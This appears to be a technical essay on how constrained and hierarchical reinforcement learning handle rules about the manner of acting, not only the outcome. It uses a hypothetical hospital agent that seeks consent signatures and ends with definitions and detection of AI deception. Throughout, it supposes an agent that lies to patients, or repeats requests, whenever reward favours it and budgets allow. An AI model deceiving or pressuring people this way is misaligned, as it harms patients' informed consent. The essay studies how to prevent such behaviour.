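The scattered and clustered options have the same expected cost, although the scattered one misinforms almost three times as many patients. The single-slip option has a lower expected cost than the clustered one, which misinforms fewer patients. If one false statement about the risks is enough to spoil a patient's consent, the chance of at least one seems the better measure. None of the three options passes the strictest test.

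Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that limiting expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation. Their training method works with both kinds of limit, because each is a limit on the expected value of a function of the whole run. For expected cost, the function is the total cost, and for probability, it is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 if not. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

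A limit on the expected number of violations also limits the chance of any violation, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi and colleagues prove that this chance is never more than the expected number, since a run with a violation adds at least one to the count. A limit of 0.15 on the expected number therefore guarantees that at most 15% of conversations contain a false statement. Such a limit can be stricter than necessary. A limit of 0.10 would rule out the clustered option even though only 5% of patients hear anything false.

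A requirement on the average over steps is weaker still. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a requirement on the whole run with one on the average safety of its steps, and describes this as necessary but not sufficient. In the scattered option, statements are honest with probability 0.95 on average, but only 85.7% of conversations are honest throughout.

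### Running one option after another

Undiscounted expected costs add up. If the planner runs $o_1$ and then $o_2$, the total expected cost is the expected cost of $o_1$ plus the expected cost of $o_2$ averaged over the states where $o_1$ might end. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) uses the same property of expected rewards to assign one number to a whole subproblem, even when different paths to an exit have different rewards.

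To calculate the exact probability that a sequence of two options is honest throughout, the planner needs, for each state, the probability that the first option is honest and ends there. $S^o$ alone doesn't provide this. Suppose the first option is honest in 90% of runs and leaves half the patients calm and half anxious. The second is always honest with calm patients, but only half the time with anxious ones. If all the first option's lies leave patients anxious, the whole sequence is honest with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. If they all leave patients calm, the probability is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The expected number of lying options is 0.35 in both cases.

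Guaranteed minimum success probabilities are easier to combine. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) proves that if every subsystem succeeds with at least its required probability from every state where it may start, the whole system succeeds with at least the probability calculated from the high-level plan. This result would extend to constraints on how actions are carried out, such as honesty, if a run counted as a success only when it also met those constraints. Neary (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, splits a requirement on the whole task, such as a success probability of 0.95, into requirements on the parts. Two options in a row would meet the 0.95 requirement if each succeeded with probability 0.975.

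A planner cannot find the percentile for a sequence of options by adding the percentiles for each option. With the scattered option, 85.7% of conversations contain no false statement, so the 80th percentile for the number of false statements is zero. After two such options in a row, only 73.5% of patients have heard nothing false, and the 80th percentile is one. Adding the two percentiles would give zero.

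In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) train a low-level agent to travel between nearby points and estimate the full cost distribution of each trip. A planner then searches for a chain of waypoints, combining the distributions by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. It rejects any extension that would push the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the total cost over the limit.

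Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze where each step in a hazardous area costs 0, 1 or 2 at random, with a limit of 10. When the limit applied to the average cost of the worst half of runs, that average was 9.20, and 11% of all runs cost more than 10. When it applied to the worst tenth, the average was 12.11, which is over the limit. They attributed this to approximations in the learned distributions. In that setting, 7% of all runs cost more than 10, compared with 30.5% for a planner that ignored cost. Changing the limit does not require retraining the low-level agent.

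The strictest test is the simplest to apply to a sequence of two options. The sequence passes if the first option passes and the second passes from every state where the first might end.

### A budget for lying

A limit on expected cost can still allow some lies. With a limit of 0.15 false statements per conversation, the agent may lie once to 15 patients in every 100, and if lying increases reward, an agent that maximises reward will lie as often as the limit allows. In the signature example, where the candid option is worth 4.374 and the misleading one 7.29, the best policy within that limit misleads 15% of patients and is worth 4.81. This policy fully complies with the constrained MDP, whereas a prohibition on false statements would leave the agent with only the candid option.

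Discounting loosens the limit on late violations. At $\gamma_c = 0.9$, a false statement at the tenth step has weight $0.9^9$, or 0.387, so a limit of 0.15 that allows lying to 15% of patients at the first step allows lying to about 39% at the tenth. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* treats discounting as equivalent to a run of random length, so a factor of 0.9 amounts to a 10% chance after each step that the conversation is over. That makes sense if the conversation really might end at any moment, but it is no reason to care less about a lie told just before the patient signs. The simple fix is to set $\gamma_c = 1$, which is safe for an option with a maximum length because the total stays bounded.

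In principle, a limit of zero on expected cost prohibits violations, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But an agent trained with the usual approach, the Lagrangian method, learns to respect the limit largely from violations it commits during training. The method penalizes violations, raising the penalty while cost is above the limit and lowering it when cost is below.

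If even the agent's most careful statement is false 5% of the time, a prohibition on false statements rules out every option that involves talking to the patient, and the agent has to stay silent. Wachi and colleagues note more generally that constraints required to hold with probability 1 usually lower the reward an agent can collect.

### Probabilistic Option Shielding

Probabilistic Option Shielding, the method of Ascari and colleagues, builds on an existing technique in which a short logic program calculates the probability that a primitive action is safe, and the agent shifts its choices towards safer actions. That technique usually looks only a step or so ahead. For an option that lasts $T$ steps, Ascari and colleagues multiply the step probabilities together and average over all the paths the option might take:

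$$S^o(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The product is correct if, given the path, the safety of each step is independent of the safety of the others. Splitting off the first step gives the recursion for $S^o$ above.

To solve the recursion, one can start with any guess between 0 and 1 for each state and repeatedly replace it with the value of the right-hand side. Ascari and colleagues prove that if the option always stops within $N$ steps, this reaches the unique correct answer after at most $N$ rounds. The proof compares the results from two starting guesses. After $k$ rounds, the results differ by at most the original difference multiplied by the probability that the option is still running after $k$ steps. After $N$ rounds that probability is zero, so every guess gives the same answer. The proof works without a discount factor, and a violation at the tenth step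 counts as much as one at the first.

The agent can also learn $S^o$ from experience, without a model of the environment. After each primitive action it moves its estimate for the current state towards

$$q(s_t,a_t)\big[\beta(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta(s_{t+1}))\,\hat S^o(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\hat S^o$ is the current estimate. This update uses the labels of individual steps, which the boundary record omits. The correct value depends on the option and the environment but not on the planner, so data collected under any planner will do. One can train the estimate beforehand or while the planner is learning.

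The shield then multiplies the planner's probability of choosing each option by $S^o(s)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where the agent has to reach a fixed goal. It has four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. Half the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The large map has 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells and no military zone, but with probability 0.3 the agent repeats its last move instead of the one it chose, so a late attempt to avoid a pedestrian may fail.

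All five baselines use the learning algorithm PPO. Two choose primitive actions, one with no shield and one with the one-step shield. The other three choose options, one with no protection, one with a penalty for violations in the reward, and one with a Lagrangian cost limit.

On the large map, the version that learned its safety estimates online had 87% fewer violations than the unprotected option planner and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian one. The version with estimates trained beforehand had close to zero violations, but the online version is the fairer comparison because it had to learn which options were dangerous during the same training run. The remaining three baselines had few violations but never learned the task. On the stochastic map, where every method learned to reach the goal, the online version had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian planner and 75% fewer than the one-step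 shield. The comparison with the one-step shield is the best evidence for looking ahead over a whole option, because both shields use the same rules.

The tuning runs for the Lagrangian baseline also show how hard it is to train with a budget of zero. On the large map, when the Lagrange multiplier adjusted slowly, the agent learned the task but committed an average of 817 violations during training. The fastest adjustment tested cut this to 206, but the agent no longer reached the goal.

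The shield makes unsafe options less likely, but it rules one out only if its safety estimate is exactly zero. Suppose a planner is equally likely to choose the scattered option and a perfectly honest one. The shield reduces the scattered option's probability only from 50% to 46%. If every available option is equally unsafe, the shield has no effect. A planner that gains from an unsafe option can also learn to favour it strongly enough to cancel the shield's effect. The consent agent has such an incentive, because lying makes the reward more likely. LogiCity doesn't test this, because a violation there ends the episode and the agent loses its chance of the reward.

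The experiments also assume that the logic program's rules are correct and that its sensors are free of noise. The options are predefined, so if every option for getting the signature involves some lying, the shield can't create one that doesn't.

### A hierarchy with a cost limit

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget instead. Their method, ITES, has a high-level policy that sets a nearby subgoal every $k$ steps and a low-level policy that moves towards it, which is much like choosing options of fixed length. The expected total cost of an episode must stay below a limit $d$. For each subgoal, the agent estimates the cost $Q_c$ from now until the end of the episode, and it adjusts the price of cost by

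$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + Q_c - d\big).$$

A learned cost model also predicts whether the subgoal is in a safe place. The low-level policy, which chooses actions to reach the subgoal, trains on steps simulated by a learned model of the environment, with a penalty for actions likely to lead somewhere unsafe.

Both levels mattered. Without the low-level part, costs in a robot maze varied more, because the agent could break the constraint while travelling to a safe subgoal. As in the consent problem, the end state could be acceptable even though the way of reaching it was not.

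In a C-shaped maze with a cost limit of 25, ITES reached the goal in 88% of episodes at an average cost of 15.2. In a harder, W-shaped maze with a limit of 200, it succeeded in 35% of episodes at an average cost of 183. In that maze, each step too close to a wall added one unit of cost and an episode lasted at most 500 steps, so an agent could spend two fifths of a full episode that close to walls and still count as safe. The method also has a small mismatch, because the limit applies to the undiscounted total but $Q_c$ is a discounted estimate, so costs late in an episode count for less in training than in the final evaluation.

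In one of the shorter tasks, driving a simulated car to a goal, which method is better depends on whether cost is budgeted or prohibited. SafeDreamer, a rival method, finished with a cost of zero and a reward of 6.6, while ITES had a cost of 21.72 and a reward of 18.3. Gorbov and colleagues call SafeDreamer's behaviour suboptimal because the cost limit was 40. But if each unit of cost were a lie to a patient, a hospital would probably prefer SafeDreamer.

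### Inner policies that cannot take a forbidden action

A designer can build a rule into an option's inner policy instead of measuring how often the option breaks it. De Cooman and Suykens (2025) do this for motorway driving in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*. Their rule requires a car to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s², for example, a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs a gap of 31.25 metres plus a safety margin. At every step, the inner policy replaces any action outside the safe range with the nearest safe one.

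They also change the other two parts of the option. An option can't start if the manoeuvre looks unsafe, and it stops as soon as the manoeuvre looks unsafe under a new prediction. These rules could leave the planner with nothing to choose, so an emergency option that brakes as hard as the safety rule allows is always available.

None of the trained policies crashed in the simulator, during training or afterwards. A baseline without options but with the same limits on its actions didn't crash either, so the safety came from the limits. The options made lane changes smoother and more consistent. The safety guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the braking rule, such as both cars having the same maximum braking.

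Butbaia, Orland and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra*, make the constraint a formal part of the option. They add a fourth element to the usual triple, a set $\mathcal{C}(s)$ of the actions the inner policy may take in each state. Before the inner policy chooses, a mask reduces the probability of every other action to practically zero. They use the constraints to keep a search for rare algebraic objects within promising regions, but the mechanism would work for any rule that one can check before acting. When they trained with penalties for breaking the constraints, the search found solutions no faster than their untrained baseline, while training with the mask did much better.

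A hard constraint of this kind simplifies planning. If no inner policy can make a false statement, no sequence of options can contain one, so the planner doesn't need a cost estimate or a safety probability. Ordinary planning still works because the option models describe what the restricted policies do. The added computation is in checking the actions. Butbaia and colleagues had so many possible actions that they spread the checks over several processors, and an agent that can say any sentence has far more actions to check.

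### Where the labels came from

In each of these systems, somebody could specify what counted as a violation. Ascari and colleagues wrote a logic program that marks a move as unsafe if it leads into a pedestrian or the military zone. In ITES, the environment assigns a cost to each unsafe position, and the cost model learns to predict it. De Cooman and Suykens had a braking formula, and Butbaia and colleagues could calculate the relevant property of a graph. The methods extend such labels from single steps to whole options, but none of them can label a statement as misleading.

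Errors in the labels also carry over to the estimate for the whole option. Suppose a checker catches four out of five false statements. In the scattered option it would find 0.04 false statements per statement made, and a safety estimate trained on its labels would converge to $0.96^3$, or 0.885, when the true figure is 0.857. More training wouldn't correct this. If the checker instead works as a mask, and the agent replaces each statement the checker catches with an honest one, about 3% of conversations still contain a false statement. The designer meant to prohibit false statements, but the mask only makes them unlikely, and the planner can't detect the difference.

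## Writing the history into the state

Labels on single steps are enough when a step can break the rule by itself, but some rules concern a whole sequence. Suppose the hospital lets the agent ask a patient for a signature at most twice. The third request may be worded exactly like the first, and it is wrong only because two others came before it.

### At most two requests

Suppose a request takes one step and the patient signs with probability 0.3. Otherwise the patient puts off the decision. A signature is again worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent has one option, which asks, asks once more if the patient hasn't signed, and then stops. No run of the option contains more than two requests, so an inspector who checks the runs one at a time finds nothing wrong.

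But 49% of runs end without a signature, which returns the planner to its starting state with the same option available. A single run is worth 4.401 and repeating the option until the form is signed is worth 7.297, so the planner repeats it. Almost half the patients hear a third request, 34% hear a fourth and 12% hear a seventh.

Changing the inner policy can prevent this only by making the agent stop asking altogether. Under Sutton and colleagues' definition, even a semi-Markov option can depend only on events since it began, so the second run starts with no record of the first.

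Without this restriction, options would not always form an SMDP. Suppose an option kept count across runs and stopped asking after two requests in total. Its first run would get a signature with probability 0.51 and its second with probability 0, although both started in the state "unsigned", so no single option model would be right for that state. A single option covering all the agent's dealings with the patient could keep count within the restriction, but it would leave the planner nothing to decide.

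A penalty on requests doesn't help either. If each request carries a penalty of $c$, then asking until the patient signs has value $(2.7 - c)/0.37$, so the planner keeps asking if $c$ is below 2.7 and never asks if $c$ is above it. No penalty makes the planner stop after exactly two requests, because a planner that sees only "unsigned" faces the same choice after two requests as after none.

The remedy is to add a counter to the state, with the values 0, 1, 2 and "broken". The counter is a small *monitor*, a memory that the agent updates at every step to track whether it has kept a rule about the history. The same option now has a different model for each starting value of the counter. The entries below are discounted probabilities, as in any option model.

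| Requests before the run | Signed, rule kept | Signed, rule broken | Unsigned, rule kept | Unsigned, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.397 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.397 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.397 |

The designer can now restrict the option's initiation set to states where the count is 0. With this restriction, the agent runs the option once and stops, and its expected return falls from 7.297 to 4.401. If a different option has already made one request, the agent may still make one more, but it needs either an option that makes only one request or an inner policy that depends on the count and stops at two.

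If a designer uses penalties instead of prohibitions, the size they need to be depends on where they apply. A single penalty for moving from 2 to "broken" deters the agent only if it exceeds 7.297, because the agent can then keep asking without further penalty. A penalty on every request from the third onwards only has to exceed 2.7.

Writing this history into the state makes the state space four times as large, so 1,000 states become 4,000. The designer can drop states that the agent can never reach, such as those where the form is signed but no request has been made.

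### Counting inside the option, reading at its end

The agent has to update the counter at every primitive step, while the inner policy is in control. In the example, every step is a request, so the duration of a run reveals the number of requests. A more realistic option would also spend steps explaining the operation, so a five-step run that ends without a signature might contain one request or two. An agent that updates its counter only at the option boundary, from the boundary record, has to guess which. If it counts runs, it may accept two runs that contain four requests. If it assumes two requests per run, it gives up on patients who have heard only one.

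The planner also needs to read the counter when the option ends. The SMDP Q-learning target includes the value of the best next option in the end state $s'$. If $s'$ is just "unsigned", that value mixes visits where the agent has made no requests with visits where it has made two, and the planner must again make the same choice for both. Even if the counter is accurate, the earlier problem returns if only the inner policy can read it, because the option's results then depend on something missing from the planner's state. Once $s'$ includes the counter, the boundary record is enough to determine whether the agent has kept the rule so far.

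### Reward machines and the product construction

The construction works for any rule that a finite memory can track. A *reward machine* is one standard way to write it down. It has a finite set $U$ of memory values, a starting value $u_I$, a function $L$ that labels what has just happened, and an update rule $\delta$, which gives the next memory value from the current one and the latest label. The machine also determines the reward at each step, so the reward can depend on history. The request counter is a reward machine with four values and one label, "request".

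The product of the environment and the machine has pairs $(s,u)$ as its states. The environment moves as before, and the memory follows:

$$\Pr\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p^a_{ss'} & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, this product is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it, and an algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy keeps that guarantee. The theorem of Sutton and colleagues also applies, so options defined on the product form an SMDP. These options can start, act and stop according to the pair.

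*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses the same product. The machine begins in $u_I$ before anything has happened, and the label of the initial state $s_0$ triggers the first update. The consent agent's counter should therefore start the conversation at 1 if the hospital's record shows that a nurse has already asked once and the nurse's request counts towards the limit.

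Working out the right memory by hand can be difficult. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove let the designer attach rewards to formulas of a temporal logic, which can express statements such as "this has happened before". Their algorithm then constructs an equivalent MDP automatically. The request limit shows why such a translation is possible. Let $q$ mean that the agent is making a request now, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ mean that it has made at least one, two and three requests so far. After each step,

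$$A' = A \lor q, \qquad B' = B \lor (A \land q), \qquad C' = C \lor (B \land q),$$

where $\lor$ is "or" and $\land$ is "and". The new truth values depend only on the old ones and the current step, so the agent doesn't have to keep a transcript. Three true-or-false statements have eight combinations, but $C$ implies $B$ and $B$ implies $A$, which leaves four. They are the four values of the counter.

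### Several monitors at once

Each additional rule multiplies the number of states. Suppose the hospital also requires the agent to explain the risks before its first request, which takes a monitor with three values (not yet explained, explained, broken). A second rule, that the agent must never make a request while the patient has an unanswered question, takes another three-valued monitor. Together with the counter, these give $4 \times 3 \times 3 = 36$ combinations, so 1,000 states become 36,000. Ten rules with two-valued monitors would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

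If breaking any one rule is as bad as breaking all of them, the designer can merge every combination that includes "broken" into a single value. The three monitors then need only $3 \times 2 \times 2 + 1 = 13$ values. But the state no longer records which rule the agent broke, and the agent has no incentive to keep the others afterwards.

The number of states grows much faster when each person needs a separate counter. An agent that deals with 20 patients and may return to any of them has $4^{20}$ combinations of request counts, about a trillion. A program can easily store the 20 counts, but in practice it can't keep a learned value for every combination. The planner must therefore either treat each patient as a separate problem or use a learned approximation that may not distinguish some counts from others.

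The extra states needn't require a matching increase in experience. The monitor's update rule is known in advance, and *Reward Machines* presents several learning methods that exploit this kind of structure. In the example, the patient's response depends on the request and not on the counter, so the agent can use one run with two requests and no signature to update its estimates for all three starting counts. From 0 the run would have ended at 2, and from 1 or 2 it would have ended at "broken". This works as long as the inner policy ignores the counter, since otherwise it might have acted differently from a different count.

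### Rules that no finite monitor can track

A monitor with finitely many values can't compare two counts that may both grow without limit. Suppose a rule requires the agent to answer as many questions as the patient asks before the conversation ends. If the monitor has 50 values and the patient can open with anything from 0 to 50 questions in a row, there are 51 possible openings, so at least two of them, say 7 questions and 12, leave the monitor at the same value. If the agent then gives 7 answers and the conversation ends, it has kept the rule in the first case and broken it in the second, but the monitor gives the same result in both.

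In the theory of programs, the corresponding boundary is between loops and recursion. Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn note in *Dynamic Logic* that programs built from sequence, choice and repetition have execution sequences that form a *regular* set, which a finite automaton can recognise. Recursive programs give rise to *context-free* sets, which in general need a stack. If digressions can contain further digressions, a rule that the agent must finish each one before returning to the topic it interrupted is of the recursive kind.

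A limit on length removes the problem in principle. If the patient can ask at most 30 questions, a monitor that counts the unanswered ones needs 31 values. But tracking this single rule multiplies the number of states by 31, and an option that stops early can still leave questions unanswered.

### Programs judged by where they end

Computer scientists encountered the same loss of information when they tried to prove programs correct. Given 15 and 27, Euclid's algorithm passes through intermediate values before reaching 3, their greatest common divisor. Harel and colleagues call the full series of states a *trace*. Dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt introduced in 1976, represents a program by its input/output relation, the set of pairs of first and last states. The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true whenever program $\alpha$ halts, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means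 that $\alpha$ can halt in a state where $\varphi$ is true.

An option model resembles the input/output relation, but it gives each end state a discounted probability instead of a yes or no. Neither describes what happens during a run, so two programs with the same input/output pairs satisfy the same formulas even if their runs differ. Harel and colleagues consider this reasonable for programs that should halt with an answer, but inadequate for programs that should keep running, such as operating systems.

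Process logic was the response. Pratt proposed an early version, and Harel, Kozen and Parikh published another in 1982 that combined the programs of dynamic logic with operators from temporal logic. Its formulas are true or false of a whole path. Harel and Singerman (1999) later designed a variant, computation paths logic, in which the expression

$$\alpha \cap (\mathit{skip}^* \cdot P \cdot \mathit{skip}^*)$$

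is true of exactly those runs of $\alpha$ that pass through a state where $P$ holds. Here $\mathit{skip}^*$ stands for any number of arbitrary steps. If $\alpha$ is the signature option and $P$ means that the agent has just said something false, the expression picks out the runs that an honesty rule forbids, including those that end in the same state as an honest run.

The extra expressiveness makes automatic checking take more computation. Deciding whether a formula of propositional dynamic logic can be true takes at most exponential time in the length of the formula. For computation paths logic with a fixed set of basic programs, Harel and Singerman prove a doubly exponential bound, and for some earlier process logics no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time. They prove their bound by translating each formula into a finite automaton that reads a run one step at a time, then using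 a version of dynamic logic whose programs are automata. To check two properties of the same run, they again use the product construction, which creates a state for every pair of states of the two original automata and so grows for the same reason as a set of monitors.

### Forbidden steps on the way to a good state

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, makes the moral side of the problem explicit. John-Jules Meyer built a deontic logic on top of dynamic logic in 1988. It has a special proposition $V$, true in states where someone has violated the rules. An action $\alpha$ is forbidden if doing it always leads to a violation state, and permitted otherwise:

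$$F\alpha = [\alpha]V \qquad\qquad P\alpha = \langle\alpha\rangle\neg V$$

Suppose an agent tells a patient something false and then collects the patient's signature on a form. The state after the false statement counts as a violation, but the state after the signature does not, since the form is in order. Meyer's definition forbids the false statement on its own. However, it permits the whole sequence, because the sequence ends in a state without a violation.

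Ron van der Meyden raised this objection with a more dramatic case: if opening the door is permitted after killing the president, then killing the president and then opening the door is permitted too. Meyer recounts it in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a 2019 retrospective. Ju and van Eijck add a milder example in *To Do Something Else*, that of smoking in a room where smoking is forbidden and then leaving it.

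In *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (1996), van der Meyden develops an alternative that attaches permission to the transitions between states. Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies*, restate the rule using colours. Each transition is green if the policy permits it and red if not, and a sequence is green only if every transition in it is green. The step in which the agent misleads the patient is red, so the whole sequence is red even if it ends with a tidy form.

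Van der Meyden distinguishes two kinds of permission. In Pucella and Weissman's notation, $\mathrm{Perm}(\alpha)\varphi$ means that at least one green execution of $\alpha$ leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds, and $\mathrm{FreePerm}(\alpha)\varphi$ means that all executions of $\alpha$ leading to such a state are green. The option discussed earlier, which is candid in half its runs and misleading in the other half, satisfies $\mathrm{Perm}(\alpha)\,\textit{signed}$ because a candid run can end in a signature, but it doesn't satisfy $\mathrm{FreePerm}(\alpha)\,\textit{signed}$. A planner needs the stronger condition because it can start the option but can't choose which execution it gets. Even $\mathrm{FreePerm}(\alpha)\,\textit{signed}$ is too lenient, since it ignores runs in which the agent lies and the patient refuses anyway. The planner should instead require $\mathrm{FreePerm}(\alpha)\,\textit{true}$,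 which covers every run.

Another repair keeps Meyer's definitions but changes the states so that $V$, once true, stays true. The state after the signature is then still a violation state, so the sequence "mislead, then collect the signature" is forbidden. This works the same way as the "broken" value of the request counter. But after one violation, every action leads to a state where $V$ is true, so every action is forbidden, including telling the patient the truth.

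Meyer describes a later refinement that classifies actions by how they change the status of the state. Moving from a fine state to a violation is a deterioration, moving back is an improvement, and an action that leaves the status unchanged is indifferent. The two ways of penalizing extra requests differ similarly. A penalty for the deterioration alone treats the fourth request as indifferent, which is why the penalty had to be so high. Ju and van Eijck instead count an action as prohibited if every way of doing it passes through a bad state, and as permitted if some way of doing it stays fine throughout. They count the state in which the action ends as part of the process, but not the state in which it starts, so an agent that has misled a patient can correct itself without doing anything prohibited, as long as the correction leads to a fine state.

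When rules change partway through a process, someone can comply at every step and still never meet a requirement that both versions of the rules contain. Pucella and Weissman imagine a university that requires students to complete their minor subject before the thesis defence, then moves the requirement forward to the preliminary exam. A student who passes the exam under the old policy and defends under the new one never has to complete the minor. An agent could likewise fail to give a patient a required explanation if the hospital changes its consent rules between two runs of an option. To prevent this, the state has to record whether the patient received the explanation, not just that each stage complied with the policy then in force.

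### Historical principles and comprehensive outcomes

Political philosophers had a version of this argument about property. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), divides theories of distributive justice into historical and end-state ones. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends only on its structure, such as how equal it is, so two distributions with the same structure are equally just. Under a historical principle, it also depends on how people came to hold what they have. If two people have equally large fortunes, one earned and the other stolen, a description of who has how much doesn't distinguish them.

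Nozick's own theory has nearly the same form as van der Meyden's green sequences. A set of holdings is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. A monitor with two values, "just so far" and "not", is enough to track this. But it doesn't keep enough information to apply Nozick's principle for rectifying past injustice, which requires knowing who wronged whom and roughly what would have happened otherwise.

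Nozick also points out that adding more snapshots isn't enough to make a principle historical. A principle that gives someone more today because they had less last year depends on a sequence of distributions, but not on what anyone did to bring them about. Monitors that read only the states have the same limitation. A state recording that a patient has heard three requests doesn't show whether the agent made all of them or the patient's brother made one. A rule about the agent's own conduct needs labels that show who acted. If the machine labels states, as in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the designer has to include that information in the state.

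Sen distinguishes two descriptions of an outcome. A *culmination outcome* includes only the final result, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process that led to it, particularly the act of choice. In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be glad to end up in the most comfortable chair but would rather not rush to take it. The culmination outcome is the same whether the host offers the chair or the guest grabs it. For the hospital, "signed" is a culmination outcome, and "signed after two requests, both following an honest explanation" is a comprehensive one.

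Sen wants to keep the idea of choosing the best outcome but broaden what counts as an outcome. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, and doesn't want them weighed as part of the goal.

### Can redescription turn every process value into an outcome value?

Sen's approach suggests a general reply to worries about manner constraints. If the description of the outcome includes whatever matters about the process, the agent can maximise as usual. Philosophers call the corresponding move in ethics *consequentialising*.

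Mathematically, the reply works. Let $U(h)$ be any value assigned to a complete history $h$ of a task that always ends. If the state is the history so far, the reward is $U(h)$ on the last step and 0 on every earlier step, and there is no discounting, then every policy's expected return equals its expected $U$. The new process is an MDP because its state contains everything that has happened. Honesty, fairness and the number of requests all become facts about the final state.

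Nozick anticipated something like this. One could turn a side constraint into a goal by giving infinite weight to not violating anyone's rights *oneself*, but he dismisses such devices as "gimmicky" in a footnote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Part of the complaint is that "only outcomes matter" no longer rules anything out once "outcome" can mean the whole history.

A more practical objection is that writing the history into the state restores the detail that options were meant to remove. In the four-room gridworld, the planner could work with two end states for each option because all the paths to a hallway end in the same cell and share that cell's value. But there are about a million possible sequences of ten moves in four directions. If each sequence led to its own end state, the planner would need a separate value for each, and SMDP Q-learning would rarely visit the same state twice.

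Few process values depend on the whole history, however, and automata theory gives an exact measure of how much a monitor must record. Two histories can share a monitor value if every possible continuation would lead to the same verdict after either one. The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that the smallest monitor for a rule has one value for each group of histories that can share a value. The two-request rule divides all possible conversations into four groups. A rule that the agent must never repeat a sentence to the same patient would need a group for every set of sentences the agent might already have used. With 100 possible sentences, that is $2^{100}$ groups, plus one for histories in which the agent has already broken the rule.

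So redescribing the state to include the history is easy for some constraints and unworkable for others, and the philosophical reply doesn't distinguish between them. The designer also has to do it before the agent starts to learn, because SMDP learning never adds anything to the state.

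## What honesty, consent and non-coercion require the agent to record

The limit on requests was easy to turn into a counter because each request is an event in the conversation. Honesty, consent and non-coercion depend partly on facts that aren't events in the conversation, such as what the agent believed when it spoke, what the patient understood, and what the agent would have done after a refusal. A designer can add such a fact to the state only if the agent can detect it, which isn't always possible.

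### Lies and mistakes

The examples so far have penalized false statements, but a false statement isn't always a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a speaker lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false and intends the other person to believe is true.

Suppose the patient's file lists the risk of a serious complication as 4%, but the agent tells the patient it is 1%. The agent is lying if it has read the file and wants the patient to believe the lower figure, but it is making a mistake if it has read only a leaflet that gives 1% for everyone. The patient hears the same words in both cases and is just as likely to sign.

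A lie can even be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead the guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there.

A label for false statements therefore marks honest mistakes and misses lies that happen to be true. Labeling lies requires comparing the statement with what the agent believed. If the belief is a figure that a program retrieved from a file, the designer can add that figure to the state, and the label then depends only on the current state and action. Beliefs that a neural network picked up in training are much harder to read. Intentions are hard to read too, but the hospital may not need them, since it presumably doesn't want the agent to tell patients things it disbelieves, whatever the reason. The article *Lying and Deception* notes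 that several philosophers have argued that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive.

An agent can be dishonest without lying. Suppose a patient asks whether anyone has died of this operation, and the agent replies that nobody has died of it this year. The reply may be true even though two patients died last December. On the traditional definition, the agent is trying to deceive the patient but isn't lying. An agent that keeps quiet isn't lying either, because it makes no statement. If it never mentions the risk, there is no particular step to label as the omission. A monitor can catch the omission if the designer has listed what the agent must say before the patient signs.

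### Deception defined by behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition of deception that refers only to how agents behave, so it doesn't require anyone to find a belief inside a program. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and test it on two small games. The setting is a structural causal game, which is a causal graph containing chance events, the decisions of several agents and their payoffs. The definition builds on two others:

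- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.
- An agent *intends* to cause an outcome, roughly, if it would not mind switching to some alternative policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway.

Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ falsely believes $\phi$, and $S$ doesn't believe $\phi$.

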